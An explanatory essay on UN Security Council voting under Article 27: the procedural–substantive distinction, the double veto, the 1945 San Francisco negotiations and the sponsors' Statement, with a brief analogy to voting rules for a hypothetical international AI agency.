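# Procedural and substantive votes in the UN Security Council, the double veto, and voting rules for an AI agency

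## How the Security Council votes

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Every state that joins the UN agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council's voting rules also affect states that have no seat on it.

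Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, divides the Council's decisions into two classes. On procedural matters, a proposal passes if enough members vote for it, even if a permanent member votes against it. On all other matters, which lawyers call substantive, a single permanent member can defeat a proposal by voting against it. This power is the veto. Members sometimes disagree about whether a matter is procedural or substantive, and diplomats call this issue the preliminary question. A permanent member has a double veto if it can veto the answer to the preliminary question and then veto the proposal itself.

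### The text and the numbers

The current text of Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each Council member one vote (paragraph 1). A decision on a procedural matter needs nine votes in favour, from any members (paragraph 2). A decision on "all other matters" also needs nine, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (paragraph 3). This requirement is the basis of the veto, although the article does not use that word.

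Article 23, which names the permanent members, still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. The Nationalist government, which withdrew to Taiwan in 1949, held the Chinese seat until the People's Republic of China took it over in 1971. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

The Council originally had eleven members, the same five permanent ones and six elected, and both procedural and substantive decisions required seven votes. According to the United Nations' *Article 27*, an official digest of the Council's practice from 1959 to 1966, the General Assembly adopted amendments enlarging the Council in December 1963, the amendments entered into force on 31 August 1965, and the additional members took their seats on 1 January 1966. The amendment to Article 27 of the Charter only replaced "seven" with "nine".

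| | 1946–1965 | Since 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Members (permanent + elected) | 11 (5 + 6) | 15 (5 + 10) |
| Votes needed, either class | 7 | 9 |
| Elected votes needed if all five permanent members are in favour | 2 | 4 |
| Members who can block any proposal by withholding their votes | 5 | 7 |
| Can elected members reach the majority alone? | No | Yes |

The last row shows the main change. The old Council had six elected members and needed seven votes for any decision, so at least one permanent member had to vote in favour. Now that there are ten elected members and the threshold is nine, the elected members can pass a substantive resolution without any permanent member's support, as long as none votes against it.

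That last condition depends on how one reads "concurring votes". The Council began almost at once to treat resolutions as adopted even when a permanent member abstained, although the phrase, taken literally, seems to require all five to vote in favour, and some early legal commentators read it that way. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) recounts that in April 1946 the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution on Spain, explaining that a vote against it would make its adoption impossible. The Council treated the resolution as adopted. An earlier volume of the official digest, the United Nations' *Article 27* for 1946 to 1954, counts sixty-four seemingly substantive decisions in those years on which at least one permanent member abstained.

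South Africa later challenged the practice before the International Court of Justice. The Council had asked the Court for an advisory opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It found that the Council had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this. To block a resolution, the Court wrote, "a permanent member has only to cast a negative vote".

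Portugal had raised a better objection in 1966, after the Council adopted a resolution on Southern Rhodesia with two permanent members abstaining. It pointed out that the practice had developed when joint abstention by the five permanent members would have defeated any proposal, which was no longer true in the enlarged Council. The UN's legal office studied the point and did not support Portugal. In December 1973 the Council adopted resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, with no permanent member voting in favour. Ten members voted for it, four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

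Paragraph 3 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on certain decisions about peaceful settlement. However, the International Court of Justice held that this duty applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists.

### What counts as procedural

Many matters are uncontroversially procedural. *Procedural Vote* (2024), a guide by the research organisation Security Council Report, gives examples that include adding an item to the agenda, suspending a meeting and inviting an outsider to speak. Votes on such matters can still be important. On 31 January 2022 Russia objected to a public meeting about its troops massing on Ukraine's border and asked for a vote on the agenda. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) reports that ten members voted to go ahead, China and Russia voted against, and three abstained. The meeting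 took place, but either negative vote would have stopped it if the matter had been substantive.

Borderline matters are hard to classify because the Charter does not define "procedural" or specify who decides. Substantive matters are all the rest, so they are undefined too. The only clue in the text is the headings in Chapter V, where "Voting" stands over Article 27 and "Procedure" over Articles 28 to 32. Those five articles cover the Council's meetings, the subsidiary bodies it may set up, its rules and the choice of its president, and the participation of states that are not Council members.

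The heading "Procedure" above those five articles is a weak basis for deciding when the veto applies. A General Assembly committee did classify decisions under them as procedural in 1948, although Belgium and Norway reserved their positions on that criterion (United Nations, *Reports of the Interim Committee of the General Assembly*, 1948). But Article 29, one of the five, lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, and these can include a committee that hears witnesses about a government's conduct. Such a committee is also an investigation of a state, which that state and its allies are unlikely to regard as a procedural matter. *Is unanimity required for Security Council missions to the field* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) describes how Council members divided on this point from 1946 onwards. Some held that creating any subsidiary body was procedural whatever its task, while the Soviet Union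 held that the task of investigating made the decision substantive.

The Charter's drafters sometimes specified the majority for a particular decision. Under the 1945 text of Article 109, calling a conference to review the Charter required the votes of any seven Council members, so nobody needs to ask whether that decision is "procedural". Article 27 instead sets majorities for two classes of decision, those on procedural matters and those on all other matters, without saying which decisions belong to each.

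The Council tried to distinguish procedural from substantive matters in its own rules of procedure, which Article 30 empowers it to write. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *Why are the Council’s Rules of Procedure still ‘Provisional’*, report that the Soviet Union wanted the rules to contain criteria for the distinction, while Western states preferred to decide case by case. A committee of experts could not agree. In May 1946 the Council settled for what is now rule 40, under which voting follows "the relevant Articles of the Charter". The relevant article here is Article 27, which does not define which matters are procedural.

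### Nine votes to two

A hypothetical vote shows the effect of the gap. The old Council had eleven members and required a majority of seven. In this example, it votes on a proposal to set up a committee of three Council members to hear witnesses about a border clash. Nine members vote for it, and an elected member and a permanent member, P, vote against.

If the proposal is procedural, it passes, because it has nine votes and needs only seven, and P's vote counts the same as any other member's. If the proposal is substantive, it fails on the same eleven votes, because P's negative vote is a veto.

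The class matters only when a proposal has enough votes to pass but a permanent member votes against it. If two elected members voted against the committee and all five permanent members voted for it, it would be created whether the vote was procedural or substantive. With six votes in favour, it would fail in both cases. Unless the Council voted expressly on the question, the votes covered in the UN's digest therefore seldom show which class it had in mind.

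Suppose the nine supporters argue that the proposal is procedural because the committee would be a subsidiary body under Article 29. P replies that it is substantive because the committee would be an investigation. The Council's president, who changes monthly in alphabetical order of member states, calls a vote on the preliminary question of whether the proposal is procedural. Everyone votes as before, with nine voting yes and two voting no.

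The outcome depends on the majority that the preliminary question requires. If any seven votes are enough, the nine members in favor have won, so the proposal is procedural and the committee exists. If the preliminary question is open to veto, P's "no" defeats the motion to treat the proposal as procedural. The proposal then counts as substantive, and P's "no" on the proposal itself defeats it. This is the double veto, and P can use it even if all ten other members agree that the Charter makes the proposal procedural.

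Under this second rule, P can choose the outcome. If it dislikes the committee but can accept it, P votes against the proposal for the record, doesn't raise the preliminary question, and lets the proposal pass as procedural. If it wants to block the committee, it presses the preliminary question. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, point out that Council practice has never required a permanent member to give convincing grounds for calling a proposal substantive. An elected member can make the same objection, but it needs other members to vote with it.

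The word "preliminary" is slightly misleading, because the Council can vote on whether a proposal is procedural or substantive either before or after it votes on the proposal itself. *Eight points on 'preliminary question' or 'double veto'* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains that the word refers to legal logic, not the order of events. The effect of a nine-to-two vote can't be determined until the proposal has been classified. Voting on the proposal first may make the dispute over classification unnecessary, since it may turn out that no permanent member is opposed. Voting on classification first lets members know what effect their votes on the proposal will have.

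The wording of the motion also matters, because a veto can block a motion but cannot pass one. In its early votes, the Council voted on the motion that a matter *was* procedural, so blocking the motion left the matter substantive. If the motion were instead that the proposal was substantive, P would need seven votes to pass it and has two. Whether the proposal would then count as procedural depends on what the Council assumes when such a motion fails, which Article 27 does not specify either.

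The Council cannot usefully vote on which majority the preliminary question requires, because the majority for that vote would also be disputed, as would the majority for any further vote. The Charter's text does not settle the matter either. One can argue that classifying a proposal is part of running a meeting, and so procedural. One can equally argue that classification appears nowhere in Articles 28 to 32 and so falls among "all other matters". A Polish delegate took the second view at an early meeting: "whether the matter is procedural or not is not a procedural matter". In the San Francisco Statement of June 1945, the great powers held that the preliminary question is open to veto. A rival solution is a ruling by the Council's president, which under rule 30 stands unless the Council overrules it.

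Rudzinski (1951), in *The So-Called Double Veto*, asked whether a permanent member may use the double veto on any matter, or only where there is reasonable doubt about whether the matter is procedural. If there were no limit, a permanent member could declare a motion to adjourn substantive and then veto it, and paragraph 2 of Article 27 would apply only when all five permanent members chose to let it. Practice has not gone that far. Council members have always accepted that adopting a meeting's agenda is procedural, which is why Russia could not stop the meeting of January 2022.

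The figures in the example are realistic. Three times between 1946 and 1948, in disputes over Spain, Greece and Czechoslovakia, the Council voted nine to two for a proposal, with one permanent member among the two against. Each time it also voted on the preliminary question, and the proposal failed.

An international agency for AI would face the same problem if its treaty gave some states a veto over sanctions or membership but let a majority set technical standards. If only one country's developers failed to meet a safety standard, the majority could see the standard as a technical decision while that country saw it as a sanction. A state with a veto over sanctions could then try to veto the standard, unless the treaty settled who classifies the decision and by what majority.

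## The negotiation of the voting rule, 1944–1945

Three meetings produced Article 27. In the late summer and autumn of 1944, officials from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China drew up proposals for a United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. Between April and June, fifty governments turned the proposals into the Charter at San Francisco. The great powers left "procedural" undefined. In the first week of June they found they disagreed about the simplest case, whether a permanent member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, and the conference nearly broke down over it.

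### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, recounts that the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, needed the agreement of every member present for most decisions but already had an easier rule for procedure. Every member of the League's Council therefore had a veto over most decisions. The UN's planners meant to give a veto only to the great powers, and the hard part was deciding how broad it should be. Stalin wanted a broad veto and, James notes, justified his demand by citing the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union over its war with Finland.

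At Dumbarton Oaks the delegations disagreed over whether a state that is party to a dispute should vote on it. The Americans thought it should not, but Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, refused to accept this. Edward Stettinius, who led the American side and soon became Secretary of State, told him that small nations would never accept the Soviet rule, but Gromyko would not recognise the point. *Stettinius Diary* also records a suggestion by Sir Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office that the Council could ask the state concerned not to vote. If it insisted, the others would at least know where they stood. Roosevelt took the matter up with Gromyko in person, and Stettinius then handed the president a draft cable to Stalin. The conference still ended without a voting rule.

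Alger Hiss, a State Department official, afterwards drafted a summary of the unsettled questions for Roosevelt. Hiss, in *The Special Assistant to the Director of the Office of Special Political Affairs*, divided the Council's work into helping states settle disputes peacefully and taking diplomatic, economic or military measures. Washington's preferred rule would take the veto away from a party to a dispute during peaceful settlement, but require all permanent members to agree before the Council took any measures. Moscow wanted unanimity for both. The British had argued at Dumbarton Oaks that a party should never have a veto, even over measures against itself, but Hiss had information that London had since come round to the Soviet view. If neither ally would change its position, he recommended accepting full unanimity "reluctantly", and only as a temporary rule.

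The Yalta formula gave Washington roughly the rule that Hiss had preferred. A party to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, and enforcement would need the agreement of every permanent member. But the formula's main distinction was between "procedural matters" and "all other matters", which was not the distinction Hiss had drawn. Peaceful settlement includes some steps that look procedural, such as hearing a complaint, and others that do not, such as recommending terms to the parties, and the formula did not specify which category each step belonged to.

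The Americans did explain one of these steps at Yalta. On 6 February, Stettinius presented the proposal on Roosevelt's behalf and stressed that every country should be able to get a full hearing. An American paper of the same date, reprinted in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, gives the reasons. The organisation would depend on the goodwill of its smaller members, so the great powers had to avoid being accused of domination. Blocking discussion would not hide their quarrels, because the world would learn of them under any voting rule and nobody could stop the General Assembly from discussing them. Free discussion in the Council would also show that the great powers trusted each other.

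The Soviet and British delegations accepted the American proposal the next day. In June, the issue became what exactly they had accepted, because the explanation of the formula mentioned free discussion but the formula did not.

### The small states' questions

The conference gave the voting rule to Committee III/1, which dealt with the Council's structure and procedures. When the committee took up the veto on 17 May, New Zealand's delegate said that the meaning of the formula was far from clear and asked the four sponsoring governments (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China) to list the decisions it covered. Only the British replied. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from Australia's two chief delegates to their government, reports that the British delegate, Cadogan, gave his personal opinion that a permanent member could block a recommendation or a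 decision but not an inquiry into a dispute.

Herbert Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, thought Cadogan had misread the text. On a strict legal reading, he said, the veto covered the whole of peaceful settlement, except that a party to the dispute could not vote. This reading suited Evatt's purpose because it made the formula look worse. It meant the conference had to amend a text that would have been tolerable on Cadogan's reading.

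He was willing to let each great power veto sanctions, since the use of force required them to stay united, but he could find no satisfactory argument for a veto on conciliation. It would let one great power with no part in a dispute stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if the other ten members and both parties wanted help. He also pointed out that the great powers could veto any amendment to the Charter, so their veto over peaceful settlement would be permanent.

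Fourteen other delegations backed him, including Canada, New Zealand, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and Egypt. Five supported the sponsors. South Africa and France said they would vote for the formula to preserve unity among the great powers, although France had proposed amendments that would have applied the veto to "decisions" but not to "recommendations".

*Voting Procedure* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report, quoted a New York Times correspondent who wrote on 22 May that the small nations had the votes to deny the great powers their veto over peaceful settlement, and that the twenty Latin American delegations held the balance. Another report, *San Francisco Talks* (1945), said that the Russians, the Americans and members of Cadogan's own British delegation all disagreed with his reading.

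On 18 May the committee set up a subcommittee to clear up the doubts. At its first meeting, the Soviet representative suggested that the members from outside the four sponsoring governments write down their questions. The Australians drafted fifteen, and the subcommittee added more. The list that the sponsors received on 22 May probably had twenty-two questions, the number counted by Forde and Evatt and by two press reports of that week, though some later accounts say twenty-three.

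In Question 19, the small states asked the great powers in writing whether the preliminary question was itself procedural or open to veto. They had therefore seen the possibility of a double veto before the Charter existed.

*Discussions at UNCIO* (1945), a newspaper report that relays the New York Times correspondent, inferred from what the small states left out of the questionnaire that they would concede more of the veto than they were trying to remove. In particular, it inferred that they would let the great powers veto armed force, diplomatic sanctions and other coercive action. This matches what Evatt had said in committee.

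The sponsors disliked being questioned. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's main drafter of the Charter, told his delegation on 26 May that the questionnaire had come from a "badly considered remark" by the Russians, and that he thought it was a device to postpone the debate. By then the Russians would agree only to a general statement. The British felt bound to reply to the questions, so the sponsors' deputies asked them to draft a summary of answers, with reasons for leaving some questions out. Pasvolsky also thought the statement's contents might go into the Charter "as a definition of procedural matters", but this did not happen.

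The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) show that some of the Americans disliked the rule they were defending. Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked why the veto had to cover investigations. Pasvolsky replied that the other three sponsors and France had answered that question, and Vandenberg observed that the United States was not free to do as it wished. Harold Stassen, another delegate, was willing to agree to something he did not believe in, but not to say that he believed in it. Nelson Rockefeller, who handled relations with Latin America, thought it impossible to justify a unanimity rule for peaceful settlement, but he also thought he could get all the Latin American votes for it.

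Stettinius asked the same meeting whether to make a last appeal to Stalin or his foreign minister, Molotov. Dulles, Pasvolsky and Senator Tom Connally advised against it. The Russians regarded the formula as a firm agreement with Roosevelt, who had died in April, and would see any attempt to change it as a breach of faith.

### The crisis of 1 to 7 June

Moscow's reply reached the other great powers on the evening of Friday 1 June. In the Soviet view, the veto applied even to the discussion and consideration of a dispute, and only a party to the dispute lost its vote. A second Australian cable, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) of 4 June, notes that Evatt had put forward the same strict reading in May. Evatt had used this reading, which the Soviet government now defended as correct, to argue for changing the text.

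The others answered on 2 June. Stettinius said that the United States could not sign a Charter founded on this interpretation. Connally thought the Senate was unlikely to approve such a Charter, and Vandenberg was certain it would not. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, called the Soviet proposal entirely unacceptable. China favoured the Anglo-American view "on the whole". Joseph Paul-Boncour of France leaned the same way, although he had not yet seen a French translation of the Soviet paper.

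Halifax told a meeting of Commonwealth delegates the next evening that he had cabled London about a head-on clash. He saw three courses. First, the great powers could declare that continuing was pointless unless they resolved the disagreement, which might mean no organisation. Second, they could propose an amendment that expressly freed discussion from the veto. The committee would pass it, but the Soviet Union might then refuse to sign, leaving an organisation without Russia. Third, the conference could finish its other business and approve or even sign the Charter, on condition that it would not come into force until the great powers had settled the meaning of the formula. Halifax recommended the third, but admitted that the resulting organisation might be stillborn and that the other delegations might not agree to it.

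The Commonwealth delegates wanted to avoid both an open breach and a surrender. Forde and Evatt thought the Charter would be "almost meaningless" if one great power not involved in a dispute could prevent it from even being considered. They argued that the League had done better, since no country had been able to stop its Council from hearing a case. They also blamed the British, who they thought might have influenced Moscow by taking a clearer stand in May, and who had sent their official interpretation to the other great powers without consulting any Dominion.

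Halifax doubted that further argument in San Francisco would help, because the Soviet government had taken a fortnight over its answer, and he thought only an appeal to Stalin might. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins was in Moscow, and Stettinius was already working through him. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, a telegram to Averell Harriman, Stettinius (1945) suggested that Harriman and "Harry" use in their talks two paragraphs of his own Yalta statement about full discussion and a fair hearing. A week earlier his delegation had feared that an appeal would look like an attempt to escape the Yalta agreement, but Stettinius was now asking Stalin to honour what the Americans had said when they proposed it.

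The two sides kept talking in San Francisco. *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records an hour-long meeting on the afternoon of 4 June and shows their disagreement more exactly than any public statement.

Gromyko argued that the permanent members must agree from the first step, because a dispute that the Council takes up may lead by stages to enforcement and even to war. He called this a chain of events, in which discussion could be the most important link. Pasvolsky argued that a permanent member should not be able to keep the Council from discussing a situation, because the Council could not judge it before hearing about it. The veto would apply once the Council had heard the facts and wanted to act, for example by ordering an investigation.

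Stettinius then read out Roosevelt's explanation from the Yalta minutes. Gromyko replied that this was an interpretation of the Yalta decision, not the decision itself. When Stettinius said that their disagreement seemed such a little thing, Gromyko asked why the Americans did not then accept the Soviet reading. He insisted that a permanent member would veto discussion only in rare cases, to protect the organisation.

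The negotiators also disagreed about whether the Council had to vote before discussing a dispute. They considered a hypothetical quarrel between Mexico and Honduras over fishing rights. Nikolai Novikov of the Soviet delegation said that the Council would obviously have to vote before discussing it. His colleague Sergei Golunsky added that a vote was necessary to put the matter on the agenda, so the only issue was whether that vote was procedural. Pasvolsky denied that the Council needed any vote at all. Golunsky asked what it would do with several items waiting. Pasvolsky said it might vote on their order, but not on whether to discuss them.

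The Americans weakened their case when they addressed how the Council could end a discussion. Pasvolsky said the Council could vote to stop a discussion that might aggravate a dispute, and that the veto would apply to that vote. Golunsky pointed out that one permanent member could then keep a discussion going against the wishes of all the others, although it could not prevent one from starting. The two American rules were compatible, but both favoured discussion, which was the point in dispute.

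While Stettinius and Gromyko spoke privately outside, Pasvolsky tried dividing the process into stages. The Council would hold a hearing and then discuss the facts that emerged, both without a vote. Finally, it would discuss what to do, which might require a vote. Golunsky still could not see how a discussion could begin unless somebody had decided to begin it. When Gromyko came back, he dismissed the search for better wording. To him, the difference was simply whether the Council needed the unanimous vote of the permanent members before discussing a matter.

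By now there were four views of where the veto should start:

| Step taken by the Council | Evatt's proposal | Cadogan, 17 May | United States, 4 June | Soviet Union, 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear and discuss a dispute | No veto | No veto | No veto | Veto |
| Investigate it | No veto | No veto | Veto | Veto |
| Recommend a settlement | No veto | Veto | Veto | Veto |
| Impose sanctions or use force | Veto | Veto | Veto | Veto |

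Stalin accepted the American position when Hopkins put the case to him in Moscow on 6 June, and the Soviet delegation told the other four delegations the next afternoon. Stettinius announced the result to the conference's steering committee at 4:30 and to the press at five. He described it to his delegation as Russian acceptance of "a procedural vote for the discussion and consideration of disputes". There would be a vote, as Golunsky had said there must be, but no permanent member could veto it.

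Stettinius asked his delegates to play down the Soviet defeat. Connally said neither side had won a decisive victory, but later in the same meeting he spoke of the American victory on voting procedure and suggested being generous to Gromyko. The New York Times correspondent also reported, according to *Veto on Discussion* (1945), that the Russian amendments that ended the deadlock fell short of the original American position.

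On 8 June the sponsors gave the committee their joint explanation, the San Francisco Statement, which answered question 19 by making the preliminary question subject to veto. The records do not show who wanted this. Hartley's notes of 4 June contain no discussion of it, though Gromyko came close when he said that everything had narrowed to whether the Council should decide to discuss a matter by a procedural or a non-procedural vote. The Australian cables do not mention it either. The United Nations (1955) index to the conference documents has one entry under "double veto", for the sponsors' Statement, and none for debate in committee.

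The Soviet Union is the obvious suspect, but only on grounds of motive. It had just lost the veto on discussion, and a veto on the preliminary question would protect it in doubtful cases. The Americans had a motive too. On 8 June Connally reminded his colleagues that their veto protected the United States from expulsion, and Vandenberg reminded them that it protected the country from unwelcome amendments.

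### The votes in committee

The great powers now needed the small states to accept the formula, and the Americans decided to press for this quickly. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), Connally proposed to present the Statement, suggest that it made detailed answers to the questionnaire unnecessary, and push the matter through. He also planned to tell the small powers that the United States considered the formula's wording essential if it was to join. Stettinius said it was time for the country "to throw its weight around", and the delegation unanimously agreed to Connally's plan for the Statement.

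Evatt pressed his amendment anyway. It would have removed the veto over conciliation and other means of peaceful settlement but kept it over enforcement. The committee debated the Statement and the amendment on 9, 11 and 12 June, and voted late on the 12th. *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945), his cable home, gives the result as ten in favour, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absent.

He called this "remarkable evidence of general approval" for the Australian view. That is generous, but he had a point about the abstentions, because Belgium, Canada and India were among those abstaining and had all declared support for Australia's general position. The amendment received ten votes, including those of Australia and the Netherlands, so at most eight of the fourteen delegations that had backed him in May can have voted for it. Connally's warning may explain some of the drop in support,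 as may the concession on discussion, which had removed the worst feature of the Soviet reading.

The amendment was not close to passing. The committees decided by two-thirds majorities, so with twenty votes against it, Evatt needed forty in favour and would have had only twenty-five even if all fifteen abstainers had joined him.

The same two-thirds rule made it easier for the small states to block proposals than to pass reforms. On 13 June the committee adopted the formula by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions. If the fifteen abstaining states had voted against it, the thirty votes in favor would have been two short of two-thirds. Many of these states were Latin American, and their delegates later resented the accusation that they had abstained under pressure.

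Evatt's fallback was a conference in the Charter's fifth year to review the whole text. The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945) record that the great powers had discussed this on 6 June. The Americans suggested a milder provision that would only put the question of a conference on the Assembly's agenda in the tenth year. Gromyko objected even to that, because it might make the Charter look temporary. Under either plan, the permanent members could still veto any amendment a conference produced, including one to redraw the line between procedural and other matters. The full conference adopted Article 27 on 25 June.

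## What the San Francisco Statement says and whether it binds

The explanation the sponsors gave the committee on 8 June is about twelve hundred words long. In the ten paragraphs of Part I, they set out how they understood the Yalta formula and why they thought the organisation needed it. In Part II they answered Question 19, on how the Council should decide whether a matter is procedural. They did not answer the other questions individually because, they wrote, Part I made those answers clear. The Danish jurist Ross complained in *Constitution of the United Nations* (1950) that the small states had asked for clarity about a long list of cases and got one direct answer.

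### Two groups of decisions

In paragraph 1, the sponsors separated decisions that involve "direct measures" from those that do not. Direct measures include settling disputes, adjusting situations that may lead to disputes, finding that a threat to the peace exists, removing such threats and suppressing breaches of the peace. Decisions that involve these measures need the agreement of the permanent members, while all others need the votes of any seven members.

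Article 27 names the procedural class and leaves everything else open to veto, which is why Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, whom Rudzinski cites, called the non-procedural class a "residual" area. In paragraph 1, the sponsors instead named the class open to veto, decisions involving direct measures, and left everything else to a majority. A decision that nobody foresaw in 1945, and that is neither procedural nor involves direct measures, is therefore open to veto under Article 27 but not under paragraph 1. If the sponsors had stopped there, they would have narrowed the veto considerably.

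Paragraph 2 gives examples of procedural decisions, all from the section of the draft Charter that became Articles 28 to 32. The drafters did not mean the list to be complete. State Department minutes show that on 26 May they added the words "for example" and a sentence predicting that several other important decisions would probably be procedural too. The final text keeps "for example" but omits the prediction.

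Paragraph 3 contains the point that Stalin had conceded to Hopkins, and paragraphs 4 and 5 bring investigations and recommendations under the veto. With Part II added, the scheme is as follows:

| Decision | Can one permanent member block it? | Place in the Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt rules, choose how to select a president, fix meetings | No | Part I, paragraph 2 |
| Set up a body or agency | No | Part I, paragraph 2 |
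| Invite a state whose interests are affected, or a party to a dispute | No | Part I, paragraph 2 |
| Discuss a dispute and hear the parties | No | Part I, paragraph 3 |
| Investigate a dispute | Yes | Part I, paragraphs 4 and 5 |
| Call on states to settle a dispute, or recommend how | Yes | Part I, paragraphs 4 and 5 |
| Take enforcement measures | Yes | Part I, paragraphs 1 and 4 |
| Decide whether a doubtful matter is procedural | Yes | Part II |

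A permanent member that is party to a dispute still has to abstain on investigations and recommendations.

The other five paragraphs of Part I defend the formula. The sponsors argued that the permanent members were keeping a right they had held in the League's Council. The Chinese delegation had asked for this passage. The sponsors added that five elected members voting together could also block any decision, and that nobody should assume either group would use its power "wilfully to obstruct" the Council.

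### The chain of events

In paragraph 4, the sponsors wrote that "beyond this point", meaning beyond discussion, a decision may have major political consequences and may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement. The chain starts when the Council orders an investigation, calls on states to settle their differences or makes a recommendation.

According to paragraph 5, an investigation might make a dispute worse. Once the investigation is over, the Council must determine whether the dispute is likely to endanger peace. If it finds that it is, the Council "would be under obligation to take further steps". Even a recommendation that all the parties requested might commit the Council to a course it could abandon only by failing in its responsibilities.

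But each permanent member would still have a veto at the enforcement stage, so no investigation could commit it to sanctions that it opposed. The early veto adds protection from having to use the later one. A permanent member suffers more political damage if it blocks sanctions after a commission has established the facts than if it prevents the commission from being sent. Permanent members have a real interest in avoiding that damage, but this is different from the danger of involuntary enforcement that the sponsors described.

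A better argument for the early veto is that a late confrontation between great powers may be more dangerous than an early one. Ross thought it sound not to begin enforcement while the great powers disagreed, because enforcement might cause a war between them. He also saw that this reasoning justifies a veto only when the Council is about to act. Extending the veto to every political question requires the further claim that any resolution may have consequences nobody can foresee, and Ross doubted that the veto should extend that far.

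Some American delegates also had doubts. When they reviewed the draft on 26 May, Stassen wanted to say that the chain "usually" begins with an investigation and that the Council "may be" under an obligation to go further. Vandenberg remarked that a chain may begin without having to finish, and Dulles said that an investigation might or might not lead to force. Pasvolsky warned that if he reopened paragraph 5, the other powers would retreat on something else. The final text includes neither of Stassen's changes. Dulles also reported that Peter Fraser, New Zealand's prime minister, believed recent amendments had freed the Council from any obligation to go further after an investigation. That would have removed the argument's middle step, but Pasvolsky thought Fraser had misread the amendments.

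It is also hard to see why the chain should start with investigation. Gromyko had argued on 4 June that discussion could be its most important link, and logically he had a point. Ross, who did not sympathise with the Soviet position, came to a similar view of the logic. He reasoned that every decision about a particular dispute, from hearing a party to the final settlement, is a step towards dealing with its substance, and so is both procedural and substantive. The only sharp definition of "procedural" he could find covered the general rules for running the Council, such as those on choosing a president, and excluded every decision about a particular dispute. But the sponsors had themselves ruled out that definition by exempting discussion, hearings and invitations from the veto. So the line at "Beyond this point" reflects the compromise the negotiators had reached two days earlier, and the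 chain of events doesn't explain it.

### Committees that investigate

The compromise caused more trouble because the two lists overlapped. Under paragraph 2, any seven members may set up "such bodies or agencies" as the Council thinks necessary. Under paragraph 5, an investigation, which is open to veto, may involve "dispatching a commission of inquiry". A commission of inquiry is a body, so both paragraphs cover it.

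One can classify the decision by its form. Creating the commission is then procedural, and the veto applies later, when the Council acts on the commission's report. But the Council nearly always has to create a body, or give an existing one a new task, to send investigators anywhere, so on this view the veto over commissions of inquiry would apply to almost nothing.

Classifying the decision by its task avoids this, and it fits the usual principle that a specific provision prevails over a general one. But the sponsors described investigation very broadly, including "calling for reports" and "hearing witnesses", so the majority's power to create bodies would cover only committees that find out nothing about a dispute. This approach is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, which lets the parties be heard without a veto, because a government's delegate who describes what happened at the border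 is both a party and a witness.

According to the United Nations digest, each side in the 1948 Czechoslovak debate quoted the paragraph that suited it, and the French president of the Council interpreted "investigation" in its broadest sense. The task-based reading is probably better because the sponsors expressly named commissions of inquiry, though they could have removed the overlap by adding a short clause to paragraph 2.

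### Two readings of Part II

In Part II the sponsors first said they believed the draft Charter itself indicated which voting procedure applied to each of the Council's functions. They thought the Council was unlikely to have to decide whether a procedural vote applied to any matter of great importance. If it did, that decision would need seven votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

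On a broad reading, Part II applies whenever a permanent member disputes that a matter is procedural, even one that Part I lists as procedural. One permanent member argued in the Council that if any of the five objected to treating a proposal as procedural, the Council could not decide that it was. On a narrow reading, Part II applies only to matters that the Charter and Part I leave open. An American representative took this view in 1948, in a passage that Ross quotes. He said that Part II was a method for "additional categories of decisions" that the sponsors had not designated as procedural or substantive, and he accused the Soviet Union of abusing it.

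The wording favours the narrow reading. The sponsors expected Part II to be needed rarely because the Charter already settled most cases. That expectation makes no sense if a permanent member can put any case in doubt by objecting. The broad reading would also make paragraph 2 pointless, because a permanent member could remove any decision from its list of those that any seven members may take. Wouters and Ruys (2005), in *Security Council Reform*, likewise describe the vote on the preliminary question as intended only for cases of doubt. They rely on Bruno Simma and Stefan Brunner's chapter in the 2002 edition of a standard commentary on the Charter, but add that practice is by no means clear.

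A practical argument for the broad reading is that somebody has to decide whether a case is doubtful. If a proposal invites a government to speak, Part II does not apply on the narrow reading, because invitations are on the list in paragraph 2. But a permanent member can reply that the list does not cover this particular invitation. China's delegate did this in 1950 when he objected to inviting the People's Republic, arguing that paragraph 2 covered only states outside the Council and that China already had a seat. The Council must then decide whether the list covers the invitation, which is in effect the preliminary question.

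The narrow American reading helps even less with commissions of inquiry. The sponsors designated them twice, once as procedural and once as substantive, so they are not a category the sponsors left out. On this reading, Part II therefore contains no method for settling disputes about them. Wouters and Ruys report that the double veto has mainly been an issue over proposals for subsidiary bodies to carry out studies or investigations.

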